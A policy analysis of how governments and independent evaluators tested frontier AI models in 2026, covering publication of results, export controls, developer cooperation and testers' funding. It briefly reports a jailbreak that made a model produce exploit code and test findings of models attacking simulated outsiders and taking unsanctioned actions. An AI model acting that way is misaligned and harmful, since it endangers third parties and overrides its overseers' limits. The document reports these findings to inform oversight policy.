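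By 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted. It told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only the right to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

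Anthropic has some reason to be more careful with a firm that has not yet shown it can keep secrets. But the right to approve a report covers its conclusions as well as its secrets, and a new firm hoping for more work cannot easily object. OpenAI's rule is better for readers because they can at least learn that something is missing, but it still depends on what counts as confidential. For example, how a company's monitoring system decides what to flag could be both a trade secret and the main thing an auditor needs to discuss.

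In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI got a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own, though they expected more transparency in future.

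The same two organisations had more freedom to describe redactions in their Hugging Face report, but they told readers that they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Authors often accept such comments, and the evaluators stood by their findings. However, the need to protect trade secrets doesn't justify changing a report's emphasis, and readers can't tell from the published text how the earlier draft differed.

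More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators that calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The call for protection addresses pressure that evaluators can face even if their contracts don't mention it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access "know that it comes at a cost".

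### How much to keep secret

Some details should clearly stay secret, at least for a time. A working jailbreak is useful to attackers until the developer fixes it, and a report of which step a model helped with in making a pathogen could be useful to them for much longer.

Officials can extend this argument to results that seem harmless on their own. In August 2026 the Pentagon's office for testing weapons took its reports off the public internet, although the law requires it to publish its annual reports to Congress. An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of the military's vulnerabilities, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The risk may be real, but almost any test result could contribute to such a profile, so the same argument could be used to withhold almost any of them. Critics suspected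 that the Pentagon wanted to avoid scrutiny, because the office had already lost about 74% of its staff. The case also suggests that CAISSI's reports might not stay public even if its founding law required it to publish them.

Companies worry mostly about trade secrets, and a leak could be especially expensive for developers preparing to sell shares to the public. Their engineers may also speak less freely if they expect their remarks to appear in a government report. The evidence that publishing results makes companies less cooperative is mixed. AISI published unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra in September and still got a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

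Publication lets other scientists find mistakes. AISI disclosed that a misconfigured router had given models a head start in Zero Energy, so readers could allow for it. A comparable error in the NSA's secret benchmark might go unnoticed. Publication also makes it harder for officials to soften a finding under industry pressure, a danger critics raised with AP. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argued that decisions with such large public consequences "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

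Testers can avoid much of this conflict by publishing the result without the method. A tester could say that experts broke a safeguard in six hours, give the model version and the number of attempts, and leave out the prompts. The public report could mark each cut and give the reason for it. Cleared officials and the developer would get the full version.

Delaying publication can protect details that are sensitive only until a flaw is fixed. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. A government tester could hold back a jailbreak until the developer had blocked it, or until a set date if the developer did nothing. Without a date, a delay can easily become permanent, and CAISI's halt has had no announced end.

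Governments that can't publish test results can still publish the rules they follow. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access to a model, and base those criteria on what an organisation does. Outsiders could then check whether the government was treating similar applicants alike without learning anything about the secret tests.

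### What a bad result can lead to

The most common outcome is a voluntary fix, such as the changes OpenAI made to its biological safeguards. A developer can also limit who gets a model. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, after showing officials what the model could do. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider release. Sobhan (2026) reported the request in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, alongside the government's much harsher treatment of Anthropic, which had begun two weeks earlier.

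A legal order is the strongest response. The European Commission can request that a developer restrict or recall a model but has not done so. In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which were designed to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

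Researchers at another company, Amazon, made the finding that prompted the controls. They got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, public reporting indicated that a US company then raised its concerns with senior officials.

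At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one working for Anthropic in the United States. It did not include details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

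The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Lutnick's letter relied on two legal grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- The Export Administration Regulations let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

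Mayer Brown considered both uses novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked it. The rule on military intelligence users is also tied to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The courts may never decide these questions if the end of the controls has made the case moot.

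On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5. Certain trusted partners and their foreign employees could use it again, as could Anthropic's foreign staff. The model with fewer safeguards came back before the one with more, which makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using a model.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The executive order signed four weeks earlier had stated that it was not intended to create a licensing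 requirement.

Officials had a reasonable argument for acting quickly, because they could not immediately know how far the bypass went and, by Anthropic's account, the model behind the safeguards could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human expert. But export controls were a poor fit for this risk, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well as a foreign one. The directive protected against American misuse only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones.

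Anthropic argued that the finding was minor to begin with. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government has published nothing that outsiders could compare with the results.

CAISI could have provided that comparison, because it tested the safeguards before and after the fix. According to Anthropic, whose account is the only public one, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic was free to describe the result, but CAISI was under instructions not to publish and could not easily qualify that description. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the testers thought highly of the safeguards both times, so their results don't explain why the government imposed the controls or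 why it lifted them.

Transformer reports that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's abilities, but that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. It attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders.

### No rule links a finding to a decision

Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. AISI cannot require a fix either. Officials can therefore ignore a serious result or react strongly to a minor one without having to explain why.

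Two cases from 2026 show how loosely test findings are connected to what happens to a model. A narrow jailbreak led to a model being unavailable to all users for more than two weeks, although Anthropic said the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Three months later, in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra attempted serious attacks on simulated outsiders in 29% of runs, and OpenAI released the model. Both outcomes can be defended, since AISI tested the model with OpenAI's normal safeguards off and the two results came from different countries. But no published standard would have let a developer predict either outcome.

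Anthropic is drafting such a standard for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

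The scheme commits Anthropic to a response but does not bind the government. To connect findings with official decisions, a rule would also have to specify who assigns the score, what score allows an agency to restrict a model, and how the developer can contest it. Anthropic has called for a statutory process that would let the government block unsafe releases on technical grounds. The company has an obvious interest in limiting officials' discretion after what happened in June, though the government could also use the power it proposed against it.

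Officials may need some discretion. A fixed threshold can miss a danger nobody foresaw, and a developer that knows the exact limit may train its model to stay just below it. Officials may also have intelligence about an attacker that test scores don't reflect. A rule could let them act in an emergency, provided they gave the developer their evidence within a few days and reviewed the decision by a set date.

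Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step under existing law. The Commerce Department could identify the technical features that concern it, then publish a temporary export classification for models that have them. Developers would then know in advance which abilities could trigger controls. The department would still need someone to measure those abilities, and CAISI is already part of the department.

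## Why developers give access, and when they withhold it

The largest developers have cooperated with AISI and its American counterpart from early on, even though neither can promise a favourable report in return for access. AISI, the British institute, says it evaluated 16 models in its first year, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that let it test their most advanced models. But in September 2026, Anthropic withheld a major new model from AISI.

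### What a developer gains

Governments employ people who have defended power grids or investigated poisonings, while developers employ far fewer of them than machine-learning researchers. A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament says that AISI builds on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre and works with the Home Office on criminal misuse. In its 2025 account of its work with AISI and CAISI, Anthropic cited governments' deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling as a reason for cooperating. Some of this knowledge is classified, so a company cannot simply hire consultants to supply it. Officials may be unable to explain why a particular answer about a toxin is dangerous, but they can still tell the developer that it should block the answer.

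Cooperation also makes a developer's claims more credible. When Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous for general release in April 2026, a sceptic could have taken this for advertising. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* recounts that AISI published its own evaluation within a week. AISI found that Mythos was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a network, which it did in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The alarming result supported Anthropic's claim, and The Star reported that security experts widely cited AISI's findings.

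The export restrictions of June 2026 suggest that companies also cooperate to stay on good terms with officials, though they rarely say so. To get the restrictions lifted, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

A company that works with testers may also influence future rules. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked developers to work with AISI on new standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. If a developer's engineers help design a test, the eventual standard is more likely to fit the developer's own procedures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for a standard-setting forum led by the United States, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported an American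 standards body. Both seem to expect some kind of standards and to care who writes them.

All these public statements are meant to persuade someone, so they are better evidence of the benefits companies want to be known for than of the benefits that determine whether companies cooperate.

### What it pays

Developers complain most openly about losing control of a launch. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers in June, it said that this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

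Developers have more to lose from waiting when competitors are close behind. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If only one of the companies had waited 30 days for a review, the other would have had a month's lead. But developers can sometimes tolerate a longer delay. Dario Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic would postpone the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. A company can plan more easily for a delay it chooses than for one whose length depends on officials, and choosing to delay can also earn it some praise.

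Testing also takes up staff time. For example, OpenAI held weekly meetings with AISI in 2025. Each additional tester adds to the risk of a leak.

A developer that gives access may dislike what the testers find, and AISI often publishes its findings. In August 2026, for example, it reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken most of the unsanctioned actions in its July incident. A customer choosing between Anthropic and a competitor that had never let AISI test its models could easily conclude that the competitor's models were safer.

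### Cooperation as a repeated game

A developer weighs these benefits and drawbacks again with every new model, so the relationship resembles a repeated game in game theory. The version below is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its quantities.

Each round is one model release. Cooperating with the testers brings the developer a benefit b and a burden c. If the developer withholds a model, it avoids c but still gets b that round, because its good reputation lasts until the government reacts. The government then ends the relationship, and the developer gets nothing from it in later rounds.

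The developer also gives later rounds less weight than the present one. It multiplies the value of the next round by δ, a number between 0 and 1, the value of the round after that by δ², and so on. A developer has a low δ if it is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Cooperating every time is worth:

(b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c) / (1 − δ)

Withholding now is worth b. Cooperation therefore lasts if (b − c) / (1 − δ) is at least b, which simplifies to:

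δ ≥ c/b

Suppose b is 10 and c is 4. The developer then cooperates if δ is at least 0.4. If δ is 0.8, it gets 6/0.2 = 30 from cooperating and 10 from withholding.

Suppose that a race with competitors makes delay more damaging and raises c to 9 for every release. The threshold rises to 0.9. The same developer would get 1/0.2 = 5 from cooperating and 10 from withholding, so it withholds. But if c is 9 for one hurried launch and then returns to 4, cooperating is worth 1 + 0.8 × 30 = 25, which is more than 10, so the developer still cooperates. A permanent race could therefore end cooperation, but a single hurried launch should not if the developer expects the relationship to last.

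A second government can also change the result. Suppose it imposes a further loss of 3 on the developer, through lost contracts or official displeasure, each time the developer shares a model with the first government. Without a race, the total loss is 7 and the developer still cooperates. With a race, the loss is 12, which is more than cooperation is worth, so even a perfectly patient developer would withhold access.

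| Situation | Cost of cooperating (b = 10) | Lowest δ at which the developer cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| No race, no outside pressure | 4 | 0.4 |
| One hurried release | 9, then 4 | 0.6 |
| Outside pressure only | 7 | 0.7 |
| Permanent race | 9 | 0.9 |
| Permanent race and outside pressure | 12 | None |

In the model, a developer that withholds access still gets the full b in that round. This is reasonable for goodwill but wrong for test findings, which the developer loses immediately if there is no test. If findings make up 4 of the 10, the threshold in a permanent race falls from 0.9 to about 0.83, and without a race the developer cooperates however impatient it is. Testers who find problems the developer wants to fix therefore give it a reason to return even without a threat.

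The assumption that the government would end the relationship is less realistic, because the government would lose too. In December 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre drew on AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra to warn that cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, according to TRT Haber. Officials who want such warnings will hesitate to refuse to test a developer's next model. If they refused for only one round, the threshold without a race would rise from 0.4 to about 0.67. If they never refused, only the loss of findings would discourage the developer from withholding access.

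Developers' expectations also matter, because δ includes the chance that the relationship continues. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, wrote that any UK strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", according to The Next Web. If developers believe him, they have less reason to cooperate now, which makes his forecast more likely to come true.

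### Lessons from ordinary regulation

In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), the political scientist John Scholz used a similar game to study how agencies get companies to obey rules. The company can comply or evade, and the agency can be flexible or insist on the letter of every rule. In a single encounter, each is tempted to take advantage of the other. Over many encounters, both can do better if the company complies in good faith and the agency is flexible. A sensible agency therefore starts out flexible, becomes strict if the company evades, and relaxes again when it complies.

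In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite pictured enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators do most of their work at the base, by persuasion, and move up to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence if a company keeps resisting. They argued that the severe sanctions make persuasion more effective, because companies know what continued refusal can lead to.

AISI has only the base of this pyramid. It can persuade and publish, and its strongest response to a developer is to stop testing for it, which mostly hurts AISI. The European Commission formally has the whole pyramid but so far has only asked developers for information. The US government showed with its export controls in June that it had a severe sanction and was willing to use it. But it had published no standard for using it, so other developers could not learn how to avoid the same treatment.

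The comparison also fails because both theories assume that a company has a rule to follow and that the regulator can often tell whether the company follows it. AISI has no rule about which models a developer must share with it. It will notice if a company launches a famous model without inviting it to test the model, but it may never hear of one that the company keeps internal. A factory inspectorate deals with thousands of firms and can concentrate on the worst, whereas AISI depends on a few developers and cannot substitute one developer's models for another's.

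Neither theory explains much about cases where a second government asks the company to stop cooperating with the first. This became AISI's main problem in September 2026.

### How AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1

Until then AISI had unusually good access for a foreign body. It was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing in April. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The export controls had cut off foreign users by then. In July, Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* cited those controls as a sign of how quickly decisions made abroad could affect Britain.

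On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a group it had formed around the original Mythos. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model for testing, although comparable American organisations had. It also reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, according to Mint. The Indian Express describes what is probably the same letter, in which AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

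Members of Parliament also had difficulty with access. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when members were away.

De Zoete argued that AISI could still follow the industry's progress because its "trusted relationships" gave it early access to other leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This argument is fair for general capability, since competing developers often reach similar levels within months, but less convincing for behaviour and safeguards. In AISI's July incident, one model out of seven took nearly all the unsanctioned actions, so testing GPT-6 Astra gives little evidence of whether Mythos 5.1 would take such actions.

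On 24 September Politico reported a possible reason for the missing model. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An unnamed senior administration official said the aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The next day an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. In its public statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, but said that AISI was still working closely with both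 companies and the US government.

It is unclear from the reports how new the policy was. The American official said it had applied to "every new frontier model", while Bloomberg called it a change. Both could be partly right. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, which would fit a long-standing policy if American agencies had already finished with the model.

It is also unclear which models the request affected. Kelly linked it to Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released two days before Politico's report, but neither company confirmed this. Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI has acknowledged not receiving.

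| Date in 2026 | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations | Anthropic's announcement |
| September | AISI does not have Mythos 5.1 | Press report, then a letter from AISI's director |
| 24 September | The White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test first | Unnamed US and British officials |
| 25 September | The request covers Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | A journalist's reading of Politico's report |
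| 11 October | The White House has reversed its decision | Report in the Telegraph |
| 12 October | AISI is testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon | The AI minister, on the record |
| 1 December | AISI has tested GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI and OpenAI, on the record |

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision. AISI published its account of Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions four weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out, so the company might have wanted to avoid another unwelcome report. But the same account also covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI still let AISI test its next flagship model.

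Pressure from Washington seems a more likely explanation. Anthropic's announcement said it was coordinating with the US government to give access to more domestic and international partners. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was in a similar position to AISI. It began testing the older Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, but did not get Mythos 5.1. A limit based on nationality explains this better than a quarrel with AISI.

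That explanation fits less well with eWeek's observation that Mythos 5 had also gone only to selected American organisations after a government review, yet AISI was still allowed to test it. Either the government's position hardened between the two models or Anthropic became more cautious after the June restrictions. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic was obeying a government request or anticipating one.

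### How much access came back

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* also credits Narayan. Both articles rely on the Telegraph, so they do not independently confirm its story.

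On 12 October Narayan said publicly that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's new model. He did not name the others. AISI's testing of Argon is weak evidence of a reversal, because Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request. Narayan also warned that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

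The best later evidence concerns OpenAI. AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, about two weeks after the model's release, and OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version. OpenAI was therefore probably sharing models early again by November. There is no comparable public confirmation for Mythos 5.1 or its successors. AISI plans to run the same hacking test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the results could show whether those include Anthropic's.

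Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. The 17 days run from Politico's report to the Telegraph's, by which time Mythos 5.1 had been on the market for 40 days without an AISI test.

In the game's terms, Britain regained access because one government persuaded another to reduce the pressure. AISI did not threaten to end its relationship with Anthropic, and a threat would probably have achieved nothing if the company was doing what Washington wanted.

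### The case for testing in America first

The American official's reason deserves to be taken seriously because a model that is good at finding software flaws may find some in American government systems, and officials would reasonably want to fix these before anyone else can look for them. Britain is a close ally, but every additional copy of the model or account with access to it makes a leak more likely. The United States also has legal authority over the companies and would probably get much of the blame if one of their models caused a disaster.

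The length of testing matters more than the order. Suppose a developer hands over a model 35 days before launch and the American agencies test it first, for 30 days. AISI then has five days, enough for some automated tests but not for experts to study a worrying result. If the developer hands the model over 30 days before launch, AISI gets no access before the public does. The two governments could avoid this by testing in parallel, or the American agencies could first check only for flaws in their own systems and then let AISI begin.

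A review in Washington alone would also leave the public with less information, because CAISSI had not resumed publishing its assessments by early November. Ruberry (2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart. If he is right about capacity, some flaws could go undetected without AISI.

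Some American critics disagree. McBride argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. He was probably not making a serious proposal, but when access depends on a government's goodwill, that government can attach unrelated conditions to it.

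### What governments can secure from one another

A 2024 agreement between the British and American testing institutes was supposed to help. The institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. But an institute can share a model only if its government and the developer allow it. The agreement evidently did not prevent the request of September 2026, which came from a White House office.

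The partnership has produced results when no one blocked access. The institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Anthropic's consent, and they needed no American company's permission to assess Kimi K3, which was already available. Joint testing lets each institute check the other's methods and can spare the developer from answering the same questions twice.

The wider network of institutes has similar limits, and its members gain no right to see unreleased models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its first joint exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had already published. Members can learn a lot from such exercises about why two teams get different scores for the same model.

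Shared methods could still make access easier to negotiate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries. If each wanted several weeks with every new model, a developer would have many times as much staff work and a much greater risk of leaks. If they accepted one joint test, the developer would have less work and less risk, and would earn goodwill in more places. Several national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, which makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's work.

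Britain has also looked beyond the two leading AI powers for partners. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). These countries can pool experts and money. Their main leverage over an American developer is their market, but they have less leverage when the developer doesn't offer them the model. Even the European Commission, with its legal powers, might have struggled to demand access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic could have argued that a model reserved for American organisations was not on the European market.

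Burnham hopes to get a "Manchester Compact" on AI through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. The compact would include the principle that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. He has also offered AISI's help to other countries. Donald Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Without American support, a compact would do little to improve AISI's access, since most of the models it wants to see come from American companies. Even with American support, the four guardrails that Downing Street has described would not settle the dispute of September 2026, because none of them commits a government to let its companies share unreleased models with another country's testers.

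## Keeping testers independent and able to do the work

The dispute over Mythos 5.1 was about access, but a testing body also needs skilled staff, computing power and enough independence to report an unwelcome result. In autumn 2026, CAISSI was short of money, had no permanent director and was not publishing assessments, even though its government wanted American agencies to see new models first.

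### Money

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. The comparison is accurate for AISI's budget before that autumn. DSIT's (2025) spending plans give AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. At $1.25 to $1.40 to the pound, £60 million is $75–84 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* also puts the American centre's funding at $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years.

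The gap has probably widened since. On 24 October, two weeks before the Associated Press article, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI without giving the period it covers. If the government spread the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI would have £100 million a year, and CAISSI's budget would be about a thirteenth of that. The earlier plan was meant only to maintain AISI's current operations, and a flat £60 million would have bought less each year as prices rose.

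American legislators from both parties want to give the centre more money. Jay Obernolte's bill to establish it in law would provide $20 million a year. He proposed an amendment raising this to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. In July the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the committee that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources".

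Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second of their four levels costs about $1 million or more. One such audit for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take at least 60% of CAISSI's $10 million annual budget, leaving at most 40% for its other work, including testing models for hacking or weapons knowledge.

### Staff, pay and computing power

| | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
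|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £60 million planned for 2026/27; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Several times fewer than AISI | 140 before August 2026, of whom 40 worked on AI safety |
| Place in government | Cabinet Office since July 2026 | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | The Commission's digital directorate since 2024 |

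The figure for AISI comes from DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, which also says that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Staff numbers for the three bodies are not fully comparable. The AI Office's 40 safety staff enforce a law as well as assess models, so they spend part of their time on formal requests and legal procedure, which AISI's researchers mostly don't have to do.

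Kratsios told the committee that the people who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty", or limited periods of government work. This is a realistic way to attract people who would not accept a government salary for a whole career. But someone on a two-year tour will probably spend much of the second year thinking about their next job, and the most likely employers are the companies whose models they test.

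More money does not solve every staffing problem, because a new tester needs time to learn the work and may need a security clearance. Testing methods also change fast. AISI rewrote its approach to internet access within weeks of its July incident, and a specialist who has been away for a year would have a lot to catch up on.

Computing power can be a large expense too. METR's investigators accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Paying for it would have taken 4% of CAISSI's annual budget. A tester with a small budget therefore has a strong reason to accept free computing from the company it is examining.

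New York has the opposite problem. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched a state testing programme at Binghamton University with more than 80 scientists and the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly. It may have nearly as many staff as AISI has technical staff, but they will not see a model before release unless the developer agrees.

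The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it by another 30. Developers would generally have to implement the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. But if the government failed to finish on time, the developer could deploy anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The deadline would protect companies from indefinite delay, but if the agency had too few reviewers to meet it, developers could release models without a completed review.

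### Changes at the top

CAISI had three heads in four months. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has also been CAISI's acting director since then.

This turnover affects testing because much of an agreement depends on informal understandings. A company that has discussed with one director how early to share a model, or what to do about a finding that involves national security, may have to repeat those discussions with the next. An acting director with another full-time job also has less time to argue with the White House over publication or to recruit senior scientists.

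AISI has had a calmer year, although the government broke up its parent department, DSIT, in July. The crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned at the time that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, which he called "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models". Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that he asked for reassurance that AISI could keep up its momentum. The government replied that AI now had a dedicated minister who attended cabinet. AISI has since published its incident report, its GPT-6 Astra study and the Zero Energy results, so the reorganisation does not seem to have slowed its public work much.

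### CAISSI and the White House

The White House's involvement in the American centre grew in steps. CNA, citing The Information, reported that around April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre with him. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to the same two men. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

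On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. This is probably the change planned in October, or a version of it. An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal transfer, because the centre stays in the Commerce Department on paper and Congress may not know whose instructions its staff follow.

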